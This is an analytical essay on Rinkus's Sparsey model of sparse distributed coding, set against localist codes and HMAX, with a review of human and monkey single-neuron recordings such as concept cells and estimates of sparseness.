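1. Each cell *i* adds up its weights from the active input units: *u*(*i*) = Σ*w*(*j*, *i*).
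2. It divides the sum by *S*, the number of active input units, to get *V*(*i*) = *u*(*i*)/*S*, which lies between 0 and 1.
3. Each minicolumn finds the largest *V* among its cells.
4. The mac averages these *Q* values to get *G*, the familiarity of the input.
5. *G* determines η, the height of an S-shaped curve. If *G* is 0, η is 0, and it increases with *G*.
6. Each cell puts its *V* through the curve: ψ(*i*) = η / (1 + e^(5 − 28*V*(*i*))) + 1.
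7. Each minicolumn divides the ψ of every cell by the total for the minicolumn, which turns the values into probabilities.
8. Each minicolumn draws one winner at random with those probabilities.

The cells compete twice. The winners in step 3 are used only to measure familiarity, while the winners in step 8 form the code. The network then learns by setting the weights from the active input units to the step 8 winners.

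Before the example network has learned anything, all its weights are 0. When it receives an input with five active units, every *u* and *V* is therefore 0, and so are *G* and η. Every cell then has ψ = 1 and a one-in-three chance of winning its minicolumn, so the network picks one of the 81 codes at random. It then sets the 20 weights from the five input units to the four winners.

When the same input appears again, the four earlier winners each have *u* = 5 and *V* = 1, while the other cells have *V* = 0, so *G* is 1. Rinkus reports that the right cell wins in each minicolumn with a probability of about 98 per cent, which corresponds to an η of about 300. At that value, the right cell has ψ = 301 and each of its two rivals has ψ = 3, because the curve does not quite reach zero at *V* = 0. The chance that all four winners are right is 0.98⁴, or about 92 per cent.

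If the second input shares no active units with the first, *G* is 0 and each minicolumn again picks a cell at random. The new code has a 1-in-81 chance of matching the old one exactly, and on average the two share 1.33 of their four cells.

Finally, suppose the second input shares three of its five active units with the first. The earlier winners have *V* = 0.6 and the other cells have *V* = 0, so *G* is 0.6. The curve is almost flat at this point, so the earlier winners have a ψ of almost exactly η + 1, and the overlap depends on η. If η is 10, each earlier winner has an 84 per cent chance of winning again, and the two codes share 3.4 cells on average. If η is 3, they share 2.6 on average.

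Sparsey has to measure familiarity across the whole mac because a single minicolumn doesn't have enough information to determine how much randomness is needed. If each minicolumn activated the cell with the largest *V*, any input that shared even one active unit with the first input would get the same code.

As a mac stores more codes, the wrong cells also accumulate weights. In a later example with six minicolumns of seven cells, Rinkus assumes a familiar input and an η of 300. When the wrong cells have *V* values near 0, the mac recovers the whole code with a probability of 89 per cent. When they range from 0.2 to 0.8, as they might late in the mac's life, even the chance of picking one right cell is close to a random guess. Shifting the curve so that only *V* values near 1 produce a large ψ brings that chance in four of the six minicolumns back to nearly 1. If it is known that the model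 only has to recognise inputs and not learn them, it can also skip the random draw and take the cell with the largest *V*.

### Codes for moments in a sequence

The 2010 example deals with still patterns, but the full model processes sequences. In the full model, a mac receives signals from the layer below, the layer above and its own level, including itself. The signals from above and from its own level come from cells that were active one time step earlier. Each cell normalises the three sums separately, raises them to adjustable exponents and multiplies the results to get *V*, so it needs support from all three sources.

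In Sparsey, the code for a pattern depends on the patterns that came before it. If the model learns the sequences ABC and DBE, it gives B a different code in each. Rinkus's web page *Formation of chains of sparse distributed codes in a macrocolumns* illustrates this with a macrocolumn, or mac, of seven minicolumns with seven cells each. As the corner of a rectangle moves across the mac's receptive field, each frame activates a new code, and the model links it to the previous one. A vertical edge may therefore have several codes in the same mac, one for each context in which the model learned it.

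If B then appears without a preceding pattern, both of its codes have equal support. Each minicolumn chooses between them at random, producing a mixture of roughly half the cells from each code. The mixture's signals to the next time step would be too weak to identify either sequence, so Sparsey boosts them. The next pattern, C or E, then determines which sequence it is. When more than three or four codes are tied, the receiving macs ignore the signals.

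The published equation for normalising the sums contains an error. A mac at the first level might respond only when between five and seven pixels in its receptive field are active. It divides the sum by the lower limit, five, so that a five-pixel edge can count as a perfect match. With seven matching pixels the quotient is 1.4, and according to the text, the model limits this to 1. But the equation, in both the 2014 journal version and the 2016 paper, takes the maximum of 1 and the quotient when it should take the minimum. A cell with two matching pixels would then get 1 instead of 0.4, every input would count as completely familiar, and nothing would lead the mac to form new codes.

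### From two edges to a corner

In Rinkus's example of the dog's nose, the sets of cells for the vertical and horizontal edges belong to neighbouring macs in the first layer, which corresponds to the visual area V1. Both sets send signals to all the cells of a mac in the next layer, V2. When this pair of edges first appeared, the V2 mac activated a code for it, and the model strengthened the weights from every active V1 cell to every cell in that code. The same pair now gives those V2 cells the largest input sums, so the mac reactivates the code, which represents an upper-left corner.

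For example, suppose that each mac has four minicolumns, that the V2 mac responds only when exactly two V1 macs are active, and that context has no effect.

- With the vertical and horizontal edges, each corner cell receives all eight possible signals, so *V* is 1.
- If the second edge is slightly tilted and its code shares three cells with that of the horizontal edge, each corner cell receives seven signals, so *V* is 0.875.
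- If the second V1 mac instead shows a pattern whose code shares no cells with that of the horizontal edge, each corner cell receives four signals, so *V* is 0.5.

Overlap in V1 therefore affects familiarity in V2. The V2 mac computes a higher familiarity for a corner with one tilted side than for an unrelated pair of features, so the tilted corner will probably get a code closer to the original corner's.

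In the localist version, the units for the two edges each send one signal to a single corner unit. If the second edge is tilted and a different unit represents it, the corner unit receives only one of the two signals, just as it would if an unrelated pattern replaced that edge. This result depends on the one-active rule. Under HMAX's equations, a tilted edge can partly activate the unit for a horizontal edge, so the corner unit would still receive more input than it would with an unrelated pattern.

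The requirement that two V1 macs be active matters too. In the four-level network that Rinkus tested, a second-level mac could respond when one to four macs below it were active, and it divided its sums by the number of signals that one mac sends. With that setting, either the vertical or the horizontal edge alone would give the corner cells full support from below, so the corner code would work like a logical OR unless context distinguished the cases. Rinkus says that a narrower range would make normalisation easier.

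Sparsey learns to tolerate movement because codes at higher levels stay active for longer. If a vertical edge moves to the right, the V1 mac changes its code from one frame to the next, but a V2 code might last for both frames. The model connects that V2 code to both V1 codes, and either of them can reactivate it later. In HMAX, by contrast, C units have fixed connections to copies of one feature. Sparsey's method can join any two successive patterns, even if they show different objects. A label can also link patterns that occur at different times, if it activates the same higher-level code each time.

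The dog's nose is an illustration and not the result of an experiment. Rinkus describes the features in the drawing as "purely notional".

### What the experiments tested

The first of three experiments in the 2016 paper tested whether similar inputs get similar codes. The model had 12 by 12 pixels and one mac with 25 minicolumns of nine cells. After it learned a two-frame sequence, Rinkus tested it on that sequence and five others, each time starting from a model that had learned only the original. All six sequences ended with the same frame, but their opening frames were progressively less like the original. The codes for the final frame shared 23, 21, 23, 16, 13 and 3 of their 25 cells with the original code, where chance overlap would be 2.8. Even the repeated sequence did not recover all 25 cells, because of the random draw. Each sequence was tested only once, and one slightly less similar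 sequence matched the repeated one, but there was a clear trend for overlap to fall as the opening frames became less similar.

*A Radically New Theory of how the Brain Represents and Computes* (2017) defines the similarity of two codes as the number of cells they share divided by *Q*, and interprets it as the likelihood of the stored input given the current one. If two codes shared 13 of their 25 cells, that likelihood would be 0.52. On this view, an active code represents its own feature fully and every other stored feature in proportion to the overlap. This interpretation relies on the paper's assumption that likelihood increases with similarity, since the overlap itself only measures how similar two inputs are.

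The second experiment used eight short films of people waving their arms, each with 20 frames of 24 by 24 pixels, reduced to thin black-and-white edges. The network had 21 macs on three levels above the pixels, and nearly 1.9 million weights. Rinkus showed it each film once, then showed it the same films again and measured what share of the cells in each mac's code were the same both times. When the model always took the cell with the largest *V*, the average was 85 per cent over all frames and 91 per cent on the last frame. With the random draw, both figures fell to 68 per cent.

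Accuracy was much lower at the top of the hierarchy, where a single mac represented the whole image. With the random draw switched off, accuracy averaged over all frames was 94 per cent at the first level, 92 per cent at the second and 68 per cent at the third. A smaller network with about 343,000 weights did about as well overall. Rinkus estimates that it stored roughly 0.1 bits per weight, compared with a theoretical maximum of about 0.69 for this kind of memory.

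In the same experiment, one first-level mac stored 45 different patterns over the 160 frames, many of them straight or nearly straight edges. Each copied an input the mac had seen, whereas models that learn by averaging over many images get features that exactly match no single image. Rinkus attributes the simplicity of the patterns to the small receptive fields, the thin edges and the limit of five to seven active pixels. Sparsey therefore learned edges in large part because of how the images were prepared.

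The third experiment tested whether the model could recognise altered inputs. A single mac with nine minicolumns learned random ten-frame sequences, and Rinkus then moved one or two of the 9 to 12 active pixels in every frame. With one pixel moved, a 144-cell mac that had learned ten sequences recovered 95 per cent of its code cells. With two pixels moved, it recovered 92 per cent after learning eight sequences. The largest mac, with 288 cells, recovered 88 per cent after learning 15 sequences when one pixel was moved, and 91 per cent after learning ten when two were moved.

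Performance dropped quickly when a mac had to store too many sequences. In single runs with the 144-cell mac, average accuracy was 96 per cent for ten sequences, 73 per cent for 11 and 70 per cent for 12. With 11 sequences, the model recovered six almost perfectly but lost most of several others.

*Superposed Episodic and Semantic Memory via Sparse Distributed Representation* (2017) reports an experiment that, unlike these three, required the model to classify its inputs. The inputs came from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The network had 672 macs in one internal layer and saw each of 9,000 training images once. Its accuracy was about 90 per cent, where chance is 10 per cent and the paper gives the state of the art as more than 99.9 per cent. The network can evidently support classification after very brief training, but the result does not show that overlapping codes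 classify better than dedicated units.

### Whether fixed-time retrieval requires a distributed code

Rinkus considers speed the most important advantage of sparse distributed codes. As long as Sparsey stays within its capacity, the time it takes to store a new input or find the best match among its stored inputs does not grow with the number stored. In *A cortical theory of super-efficient probabilistic inference based on sparse distributed representations* (2013), Rinkus says that no other published system can do this. He repeats the claim in the 2016 paper, naming HMAX and convolutional networks among the models that have not been shown to do it.

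The claim about Sparsey itself is correct, because no step in the algorithm goes through the stored items one by one. A mac with 288 cells computes 288 values of *V* whether it has stored one input or a hundred.

A localist group of fixed size has the same property, however. Each unit stores one item in its weights, all units compute their matches in parallel, and a winner-take-all competition selects the best match. To store a new item, the group sets the weights of an unused unit. The time depends on how many units the group has, not on how many are in use. *Reducing the computational footprint for real-time BCPNN learning* describes a similar model of the cortex, in which about 100 minicolumns compete within each larger column. Each minicolumn can represent one value of an attribute, and a single round of competition compares them all.

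In 2010, Rinkus discussed a similar model in which whole minicolumns compete. One objection was that such a column could represent only about 70 features. That objection concerns capacity, not speed. A localist group that has used all its units needs more to learn new features. The larger group takes longer to simulate on an ordinary computer, but a full mac also has to grow or stop learning.

Rinkus also argues that a localist system has to compute how similar items are, because its codes do not reflect similarity, whereas overlapping codes give the best match immediately. But Sparsey also computes similarity when it adds up the weights in its first step. In a localist group, the same sum directly measures how well the input matches one stored item. If only one unit can be active, the next layer does not receive the other units' sums, so Sparsey's codes carry more information about similarity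 in that case. A localist group without that restriction can pass on all the sums, as HMAX's C2 layer does.

Rinkus points out that each weight in a distributed code carries information about several items, so a mac might store more items than a localist group with the same number of units or weights. The third experiment allows a rough comparison of capacity. Each frame in its context is one item, so 15 sequences of ten frames make 150 items. The last column of the table gives the number of weights in a localist group with one unit per item, assuming every unit receives input from all 144 pixels and all the units in the group.

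| Cells in the mac | Items stored | Items per cell | Code cells recovered, one pixel moved | Weights in the mac | Weights in a localist group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 108 | 80 | 0.74 | 96% | 25,920 | 17,920 |
| 144 | 100 | 0.69 | 95% | 39,168 | 24,400 |
| 216 | 120 | 0.56 | 88% | 72,576 | 31,680 |
| 288 | 150 | 0.52 | 88% | 115,200 | 44,100 |

In every row, the mac stored fewer items than it had cells, so a localist group could have given each item its own unit and still used fewer units and weights. It would probably also have made fewer errors, because a frame with one pixel moved keeps at least eight of its original active pixels, while two random frames share fewer than one on average. The right unit would therefore almost always match best.

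These results may understate what a mac can hold. If the codes were random, storing 150 items in the largest mac would have set only about 29 per cent of the weights from the pixels, which is far from saturation. Rinkus attributes the lower capacity in the test with two pixels moved to the random draw, because less familiar inputs make the probabilities more even.

The theoretical advantage depends heavily on how many cells are active. Suppose a mac with 1,400 cells receives input from an identical mac through 1.96 million weights. A localist group with as many units and weights could store 1,400 items. If the mac has 70 minicolumns of 20 cells, as Rinkus estimates for the cortex, each stored item sets one weight in 400. After 1,400 random items, about 97 per cent of the weights are set. A wrong cell then has about a 12 per cent chance of receiving all 70 signals. In a typical minicolumn,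 about two of the 19 wrong cells therefore tie with the right one, and the mac would recover well under half of each code.

With ten minicolumns of 140 cells in both macs, each item sets one weight in 19,600. After 10,000 random items, 40 per cent of the weights are set, and a wrong cell has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of receiving all ten signals. Each minicolumn has 139 wrong cells, but ties are still rare, so the mac recovers nearly all of each code. It stores about seven items per cell, with the same number of cells and weights as before. Similar inputs would be harder to keep apart than random ones, because Sparsey gives them overlapping codes.

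## What one active cell reveals in Sparsey

In the localist version of the dog's nose, an observer who sees the vertical-edge unit active knows which feature the group has detected. An active cell in a Sparsey mac is harder to interpret, because it belongs to the codes of several features and any of them could have activated it. Rinkus stresses that the cell's *V*, which measures how well the current input matches its weights, likewise gives the support for the whole set of features whose codes include that cell.

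Suppose a cell in the 2010 model belongs to two codes. The first stored input had pixels 1 to 5 active and the second had pixels 6 to 10, so the cell now has a weight of 1 from all ten. Either input gives it a *V* of 1. An input with pixels 1, 2, 6, 7 and 8 also gives it a *V* of 1, although the mac has never received that input and it matches neither stored input well. Only the other cells distinguish the new input from the stored ones. The new input gives cells in only the first code a *V* of 0.4 and cells in only the second a *V* of 0.6. If the mac has four minicolumns and the two codes share only this one cell, the familiarity of the new input is 0.7, compared with 1 for a stored input.

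### Counting the candidates

How much one active cell reveals depends on how many codes the mac has stored. Rinkus estimates that a mac in the cortex has 70 minicolumns of 20 cells, but he does not work out what a single cell would reveal in one. If such a mac has stored 1,000 features, each with a random code, any given cell belongs to about 50 of the codes.

- One active cell leaves about 50 other candidates (999/20).
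- Two active cells leave about 2.5 (999/400).
- Three active cells leave about 0.1 (999/8,000).

Three cells therefore identify the feature with about 88 per cent probability, and four with about 99 per cent. A mac that takes input from an identical mac could store this many random codes and still recover nearly all of each one.

The observer needs a list of which 70 cells make up each of the 1,000 codes. The list would be useless for any other copy of the model, because the first input gets a random code, so two copies trained on the same images would assign different cells. A later mac doesn't need the list because its weights already connect the codes it has received to its own codes.

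An observer without the list would have to present features one by one and see which activate the cell. If the observer tests 20 of the 1,000 features, about 36 per cent of cells will respond to none of them and 38 per cent to exactly one. The cells that respond to exactly one would look like dedicated units, although each belongs to about 50 codes.

Still, a Sparsey cell provides more information on average than a localist unit. An active localist unit is much easier to interpret, but it is active for only one feature in 1,000, while a Sparsey cell is active for one in 20. If all 1,000 features are equally common, the localist unit provides an average of about 0.011 bits of information across its active and inactive states, and the Sparsey cell about 0.29, out of the ten or so needed to identify a feature.

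### When similar features share cells

Sparsey assigns codes at random only when an input is completely new. Similar inputs get overlapping codes, so the inputs that could have activated a given cell tend to resemble one another.

For example, suppose the 1,000 features form 20 families of 50. Two features from the same family share half their cells on average, while features from different families share one cell in 20, as before. The table gives the average number of other candidates that remain.

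| Active cells seen | Random codes | Same family | Other families |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 24.5 | 47.5 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 12.3 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 6.1 | 0.12 |

The correct family contains a twentieth of all the features, but it supplies about a third of the other candidates after the observer sees one active cell and five-sixths after two. The observer therefore learns the family quickly but takes longer to identify the feature. The observer needs nine cells to reduce the other candidates to an average of about 0.1, compared with three for random codes.

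One cell thus gives coarse information that may be hard to put into words. Rinkus calls the similarity measure within a mac "extremely primitive", since it only counts the active inputs that two patterns share. Features that share a first-level cell may look alike pixel by pixel and have nothing else in common. Two pictures of one object in different positions may share no active pixels, so that their first-level codes overlap only by chance. In the example above, the cell's responses favour one family, but most of the candidates it leaves come from other families, so the cell is polysemantic.

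The random draw adds another difficulty. A 2023 version of *A Radically New Theory of how the Brain Represents and Computes* reports a simulation in which a mac with 24 minicolumns of eight cells learned six images, each with 12 of its 144 pixels active and no active pixels in common. A seventh image shared five active pixels with the first, three with the second and at most two with any other. Its code shared 18 of its 24 cells with the first image's code and 12 with the second's.

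Three cells picked at random from the seventh image's code have only a 40 per cent chance of all belonging to the first image's code. Reading many cells and choosing the stored code that matches most of them is safer. Rinkus suggests that later stages could do something similar by setting a threshold below a perfect match.

### Tuning curves as by-products

A neuron's tuning curve is a graph of its response as one property of the stimulus varies, such as the orientation of a bar. The classical curve is bell-shaped and peaks at the neuron's preferred orientation. According to *A Radically New Theory of how the Brain Represents and Computes*, most theories of how populations of neurons represent probabilities assume such curves. They treat each neuron's firing rate as a noisy estimate of the probability that its preferred feature is present. Rinkus therefore considers these theories fundamentally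 localist, even though they combine the responses of many neurons.

In Sparsey, all weights start at 0, so a cell has no preference until the mac includes it in a code. If similar bars get overlapping codes, a cell in the code for a vertical bar will probably also be in the code for a slightly tilted bar, but not in the code for a horizontal one. An experimenter who tested the cell with simple bars would find a tuning curve that peaks near vertical. On this account, the tuning is a by-product of storing overlapping codes, since no step of the algorithm gives the cell a preferred orientation.

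An on/off cell can have a graded tuning curve because of the random draw. In the earlier example with four minicolumns, a cell in the stored code won about 98 per cent of the time when the stored input was repeated, 84 per cent for an input that shared three of its five pixels (with η at 10) and 33 per cent for one that shared none. If an experimenter switched off learning and averaged many trials, those percentages would be points on the cell's tuning curve. The variation between trials would conventionally be explained as noise in the neuron, but Sparsey is designed to add it to control how much codes overlap.

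Rinkus's argument shows that tuning curves need not be built in. It does not show that they are by-products in the brain, because tuning and overlap describe the same facts. Both can be read from a table with a row for each stimulus, a column for each cell and a mark wherever a cell belongs to a stimulus's code. Each row is a code, and each column is a cell's tuning. The fraction of cells in the code for a vertical bar that also respond to a tilted bar is the overlap between the two codes. A model with built-in tuning curves could produce the same table.

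Researchers would need to know how the tuning arose to tell the two accounts apart. Rinkus expects a cell's preferences to depend on the experiences whose codes have included it, so even immediate neighbours may differ. A test with only simple bars could also miss responses to more complex patterns. Testing whether real neurons behave this way would require recordings.

### Overlap read as likelihood

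Rinkus treats the overlap between codes as a likelihood, so an active code would transmit support for every stored feature at once. His example stores five features, A to E, in a mac with seven minicolumns. When A's code is fully active, four of the seven cells in B's code and three of the seven in C's are also active, which gives likelihoods of 4/7 for B and 3/7 for C. In the 2023 version, D's likelihood is 2/7 and E's is 0.

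The overlap does affect later macs. When A's code is active, a cell that has learned to respond to B's code receives four of its seven usual signals, but they are the same four whatever the image looked like. To represent different likelihoods, the mac would have to activate a different set of cells. An observer also can't read a likelihood from one cell. A cell that A and B share is on whether B's code is fully active or only 4/7 active, so the observer has to check all seven of B's cells.

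These fractions can be read as likelihoods, but not as the probabilities of five alternatives of which only one is present, because they add up to 16/7. In statistics, the likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true, and likelihoods need not add up to 1. To turn them into probabilities, one multiplies each by how common its hypothesis is and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose A and B are the only candidates, with likelihoods of 1 and 4/7, and B is ten times as common. B then has a probability of about 85 per cent, even though A has the higher likelihood given the active code.

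Sparsey's weights mostly don't reflect how common a feature is, because each weight reaches its full value the first time its two cells are active together. When a pattern from two learned sequences appears without context, the mixture of its two codes is even, and it would still be even if one sequence had occurred nine times as often as the other. The mixture is therefore a good estimate only if both sequences are equally common.

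Even when features are equally common, overlap may rank them correctly without measuring how much more likely one is than another. In the simulation with six stored images, suppose the seventh is a corrupted copy of one of them, and each pixel had a 10 per cent chance of flipping. The seventh image differs from the first in 14 pixels and from the second in 18. The first is therefore 9⁴, or 6,561, times as likely to be the source, but only 1.5 times as many of its code's cells are active. Overlap also depends on the model's settings. In the earlier example, a higher η increased it even though the evidence was the same.

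The codes of unrelated features also overlap with the active code by chance. In the mac with 1,000 random codes, each absent feature's code has about 5 per cent of its cells active, and these overlaps add up to about 50 complete codes. If an observer rescaled all the overlaps to add up to 1, the feature present would get a probability of only about 2 per cent. To avoid this, the observer would first have to subtract the overlap expected by chance.

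If the hypotheses are equally common and the input is a corrupted version of one of them, a closer match is more likely to be the source, so overlap can rank the hypotheses by probability. When the image is clear, overlap measures only resemblance. For example, a clearly visible vertical edge does not have a 4/7 chance of being a tilted one, however similar their codes are.

### Removing one cell

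If a strict localist group loses its unit for vertical edges, it can no longer represent that feature, but it keeps all the others. When a vertical edge appears, the competition selects the next-best unit, perhaps the one for a slightly tilted edge.

In the mac with 1,000 random codes, a cell belongs to about 50 of them. Deleting it removes one of the 70 cells in each of those codes and leaves the other 950 or so unchanged.

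Deleting one unit at random causes the same total loss on average in both kinds of code. In Sparsey, fifty codes each lose one of their 70 cells, which adds up to about 0.71 of a code. A localist group of 1,400 units with 1,000 features has 400 unused units, so the deletion destroys 0.71 of a feature on average. But any localist loss falls entirely on one feature, while Sparsey spreads the loss so thinly that it would rarely affect a later mac. Deleting 140 cells at random would destroy about 100 features in the localist group. In Sparsey, each code would keep about 63 of its 70 cells, and since an unrelated code shares only three or four cells with it, the two would still be easy to tell apart.

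Similar features are less protected against the loss of a cell. If two codes share 67 of their 70 cells, only three cells in each distinguish it from the other. Deleting one of those three removes a third of the evidence for that feature over the other. A localist group could also protect its features by giving each one several duplicate units, but it would then store fewer features.

Researchers often try to find out what a unit does by removing it and observing what the network can no longer do, a method called ablation. This works well in a strict localist group, where each deletion removes one feature. In Sparsey, an experimenter could delete each of the 1,400 cells in turn, restoring it before deleting the next, and find almost no effect each time, even though the cells together store every feature. Deleting a single cell therefore does not show whether it is unused or serves 50 features.

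A clear effect can also be misleading. In a mac close to its capacity, losing one cell might make some codes fail. An experimenter who tests 20 of the 1,000 features will, on average, include only one whose code contains the deleted cell. If recognition of that feature fails and the other 19 are unaffected, the cell will look dedicated to that feature.

Deleting all the cells in one code would be more informative. With random codes, this would eliminate one feature and remove only three or four of the 70 cells in each of the other codes. But the experimenter would need to know the code beforehand, and the deletion would also damage the codes of similar features. In Rinkus's example with five features, deleting the seven cells of A's code would also remove four of the seven cells in B's.

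## What recordings from single neurons show

Recording from one neuron is much like observing only one unit in a vision model. A fine wire in the brain picks up spikes, the brief electrical pulses that neurons send, from the few cells nearest its tip, but misses nearly all the cells around them. Calcium imaging films a dye that brightens when a neuron fires. It can show hundreds of cells at once, but the brightness changes more slowly than the spikes do. Supporters of both localist and distributed codes have drawn on such recordings.

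### Cells that respond to one person

In 1969 the neuroscientist Jerry Lettvin introduced the term "grandmother cell" for a neuron that would respond to one's grandmother and to nothing else. The best-known candidates come from people with epilepsy whose surgeons had implanted electrodes to find where the seizures began. Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues recorded from eight such patients for *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (2005). The electrodes were in the medial temporal lobe, which receives input from the last stages of visual processing and helps to form memories. This region is outside the visual cortex, so the recordings are only indirect evidence about the layers that HMAX and Sparsey describe.

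Each patient first saw about 94 pictures of people, buildings, animals and objects. In a later session, the researchers showed three to eight different pictures of each person or thing that had produced a response. They counted a response only if a cell's firing rose at least five standard deviations above its background level and included at least two spikes.

The researchers recorded 993 signals, 343 from single neurons and 650 that each came from several neurons they could not separate. Of these, 132 responded to at least one picture, and on average those 132 responded to 2.8 per cent of the pictures, or two or three out of about 89. Fifty-one of them responded consistently to different pictures of the same person or thing: 38 to people, six to buildings, five to animals and two to food.

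One neuron responded to all seven pictures that showed the actress Jennifer Aniston alone. It fired an average of 4.85 spikes between 300 and 600 milliseconds after each picture appeared, and was otherwise almost silent. The other 80 pictures, including those of Aniston with the actor Brad Pitt, produced no significant response, so the neuron could be silent even when Aniston was in the picture.

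A neuron in another patient responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her and her written name. A third signal responded to both the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple, which the patient had mistaken for the opera house. These responses depended on what the patient recognised, not on the shapes in the picture. Researchers now call such neurons concept cells.

According to the review *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe*, the firing of these neurons reveals which person a patient is looking at, but generally not which picture of that person. Even a very selective cell is not a perfect indicator. The review describes one that fired 45 per cent of its spikes in response to a picture of Stonehenge, and the rest during 11 other pictures or between trials. An observer who guessed Stonehenge from a single spike would be wrong slightly more often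 than right, though a burst of spikes would be better evidence.

Quian Quiroga and colleagues did not conclude that each cell represents one thing. Eight of the recorded signals responded to two different people or things, although six of these came from several neurons at once and might have mixed two selective cells. The sessions also covered only a tiny fraction of what a patient could recognise. If each cell responded to just one of 10,000 familiar things, showing 100 of them would produce a response in only one cell in 100. The researchers found pictures that produced responses far more often than that, partly because they reused pictures that had already worked.

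### How many things one cell responds to

Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues, in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, turned this last argument into an estimate. They used 1,425 signals from 34 sessions with 11 patients. The quantity they wanted, *a*, is the fraction of all the things a person recognises that make a given cell respond. The estimate has six steps:

1. Treat every response as on or off, using a threshold such as the five standard deviations above.
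2. Before looking at the data, treat all values of *a* between 0 and 1 as equally likely.
3. For each value of *a*, work out how probable the observed result would be. If a cell responds to *s* of *S* pictures, that probability is proportional to *a*^*s* × (1 − *a*)^(*S* − *s*).
4. Use Bayes' rule to turn these probabilities into a curve showing how likely each value of *a* is.
5. Do the same for a whole session, using the number of cells that responded to anything and the number of pictures that made any cell respond. Cells that stayed silent then count as evidence too.
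6. Average the curves from all the sessions.

The mean of the averaged curve is 0.54 per cent with a threshold of five standard deviations and 1.2 per cent with a threshold of three. Waydo and colleagues conclude that *a* most likely lies between 0.2 and 1 per cent.

An adult recognises perhaps 10,000 to 30,000 kinds of object, so a cell that responds to 0.54 per cent of them responds to roughly 50 to 150. The average share of cells that an object activates must equal the average share of objects that activate a cell, so a typical picture would activate about five million of the billion or so neurons in the medial temporal lobes.

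The formula in step 3 also shows why a short test makes a cell look selective. If a cell responds to 0.54 per cent of things and an experimenter shows it 88 unrelated pictures, it has a 62 per cent chance of responding to none of them, a 30 per cent chance of responding to exactly one and an 8 per cent chance of responding to more. Nearly four-fifths of the cells that respond at all would respond to a single picture, although 50 to 150 things activate each cell. If all we know about a cell is that it responded to one picture in 100, the most likely value of *a* is 1 per cent, and values up to about 4.6 per cent remain plausible.

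Waydo and colleagues checked the model against the recordings. For a typical session, it predicts that 15.9 cells will respond and that 17.9 pictures will trigger a response. The actual averages were 7.9 cells and 16.4 pictures. They consider the agreement very good, but only half as many cells responded as predicted, and each of those responded to at least two pictures on average instead of 1.3. This could happen if some cells take no part in recognising objects and the others respond to more things than the average suggests. When they left out half the unresponsive cells, the estimate rose to 0.9 per cent, or 90 to 270 things per cell.

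Other biases work in the opposite direction. In the hippocampus, which is part of this region, 120 to 140 neurons may lie within range of a group of four wires, but researchers typically identify only one to five at each electrode. Most of the others are silent during the session. The pictures also showed things the patients knew well, and familiar things may produce more responses than unfamiliar ones. Waydo and colleagues therefore treat their result as an upper limit. Counting the silent cells would lower the average over all neurons, but it would not make the recorded cells more selective.

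The estimate of 50 to 150 things per cell also assumes that the cells store all the objects a person is familiar with. They might instead store only a few hundred things that are currently familiar or recent, in which case each cell might respond to only one or a few of them.

Energy use is another argument against dense codes. Waydo (2008), in *Explicit Object Representation by Sparse Neural Codes*, recounts the neuroscientist Peter Lennie's calculation that the human cortex has enough energy for an average of about 0.8 spikes per second per neuron. If active neurons fire 50 times a second, no more than 1.6 per cent of them can be active at once.

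### Inferotemporal cells

The inferotemporal cortex is the last stage of the visual system before the medial temporal lobe. *Single Neuron Coding of Identity in the Human Hippocampal Formation* (Rey, Gori and colleagues, 2020) contrasts the two regions. Inferotemporal cells respond to complex images in a graded way, so the strength of their responses can distinguish one image from another.

To find out what such a cell prefers, the neuroscientist Keiji Tanaka and colleagues showed a monkey many objects, then simplified the most effective one until the response began to weaken. The cells in one cluster responded to star-like shapes but preferred different numbers of points. Földiák describes three limits of this method. The experimenter chooses the simplifications, so the final shape is only the best of those shown. The cell may also have a second, unrelated preference that the search never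 finds. Adding other features to an effective shape can stop the response, so the cell does not reliably signal that the shape is present.

Földiák notes that a cell that responds to faces might need the whole face or just two bars in a line, like a pair of eyebrows. Recordings are therefore likely to overstate the selectivity of some cells. They are also likely to miss the most selective cells, because an experimenter who can't find a picture that a cell responds to moves on to the next one.

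Published figures for selectivity also depend on how researchers calculate them. A common index is the square of a cell's average response divided by the average of its squared responses. For an on/off cell without noise, this equals the fraction of pictures that activate the cell. But if a cell fires ten spikes for 1 per cent of pictures and none for the rest, and noise adds an average of one spike with a standard deviation of one, the index is 38 per cent rather than 1 per cent. When Waydo applied it to the 1,425 human signals, the average was also about 38 per cent, or 17 per cent after subtracting background firing. Counting strong responses gave 1.5 per cent.

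This makes it risky to compare human and monkey figures directly. In 1995 Edmund Rolls and Martin Tovee subtracted background firing and applied the same index to face-responsive cells in a nearby part of monkey temporal cortex. The average was 33 per cent for a set of 23 faces and 45 other images. Waydo points out that the mix of pictures could explain this. A cell that responded equally to every face and to nothing else would score 34 per cent. But for faces alone the average was 60 per cent, which suggests that most of these cells respond to many different faces.

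Averages for single cells and for whole populations may also differ. *Comparison of IT Neural Response Statistics with Simulations* reports that one group of researchers found single-cell selectivity to be identical to the share of inferotemporal cells that one image activates, while another group found that they differ.

### What decoding from many cells can prove

Researchers can also record from several cells and measure how well their combined activity identifies an image. In 1996 Larry Abbott, Rolls and Tovee did this with 14 face-selective cells from monkeys shown 20 faces, and extrapolated to larger sets. They estimated that *N* cells can distinguish about 3 × 2^(0.4*N*) faces with 50 per cent accuracy, which for 14 cells is about 145. If each cell responded to only one face, 14 cells could identify only 14 faces. Abbott and colleagues concluded that the code was "truly distributed".

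Page (2017), in *Localist models are compatible with information measures, sparseness indices and complementary learning*, accepts the measurements but rejects the conclusion. A cell dedicated to one face may also respond weakly to similar faces. For example, if someone's great-aunt looked like their grandmother, a cell for the great-aunt would respond more to a picture of the grandmother than to one of a wrestler. The cell could help distinguish the grandmother from the wrestler, although it represents neither. Page simulated a network with dedicated units, using 110 faces each described by 50 numbers, and reproduced the pattern in the monkey data.

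This objection seems right. In HMAX, too, a classifier can distinguish a rapidly growing number of objects as it reads more units, even though each unit has its own template. Good decoding from a group of cells shows that information is spread across them, but not whether each cell also represents one thing.

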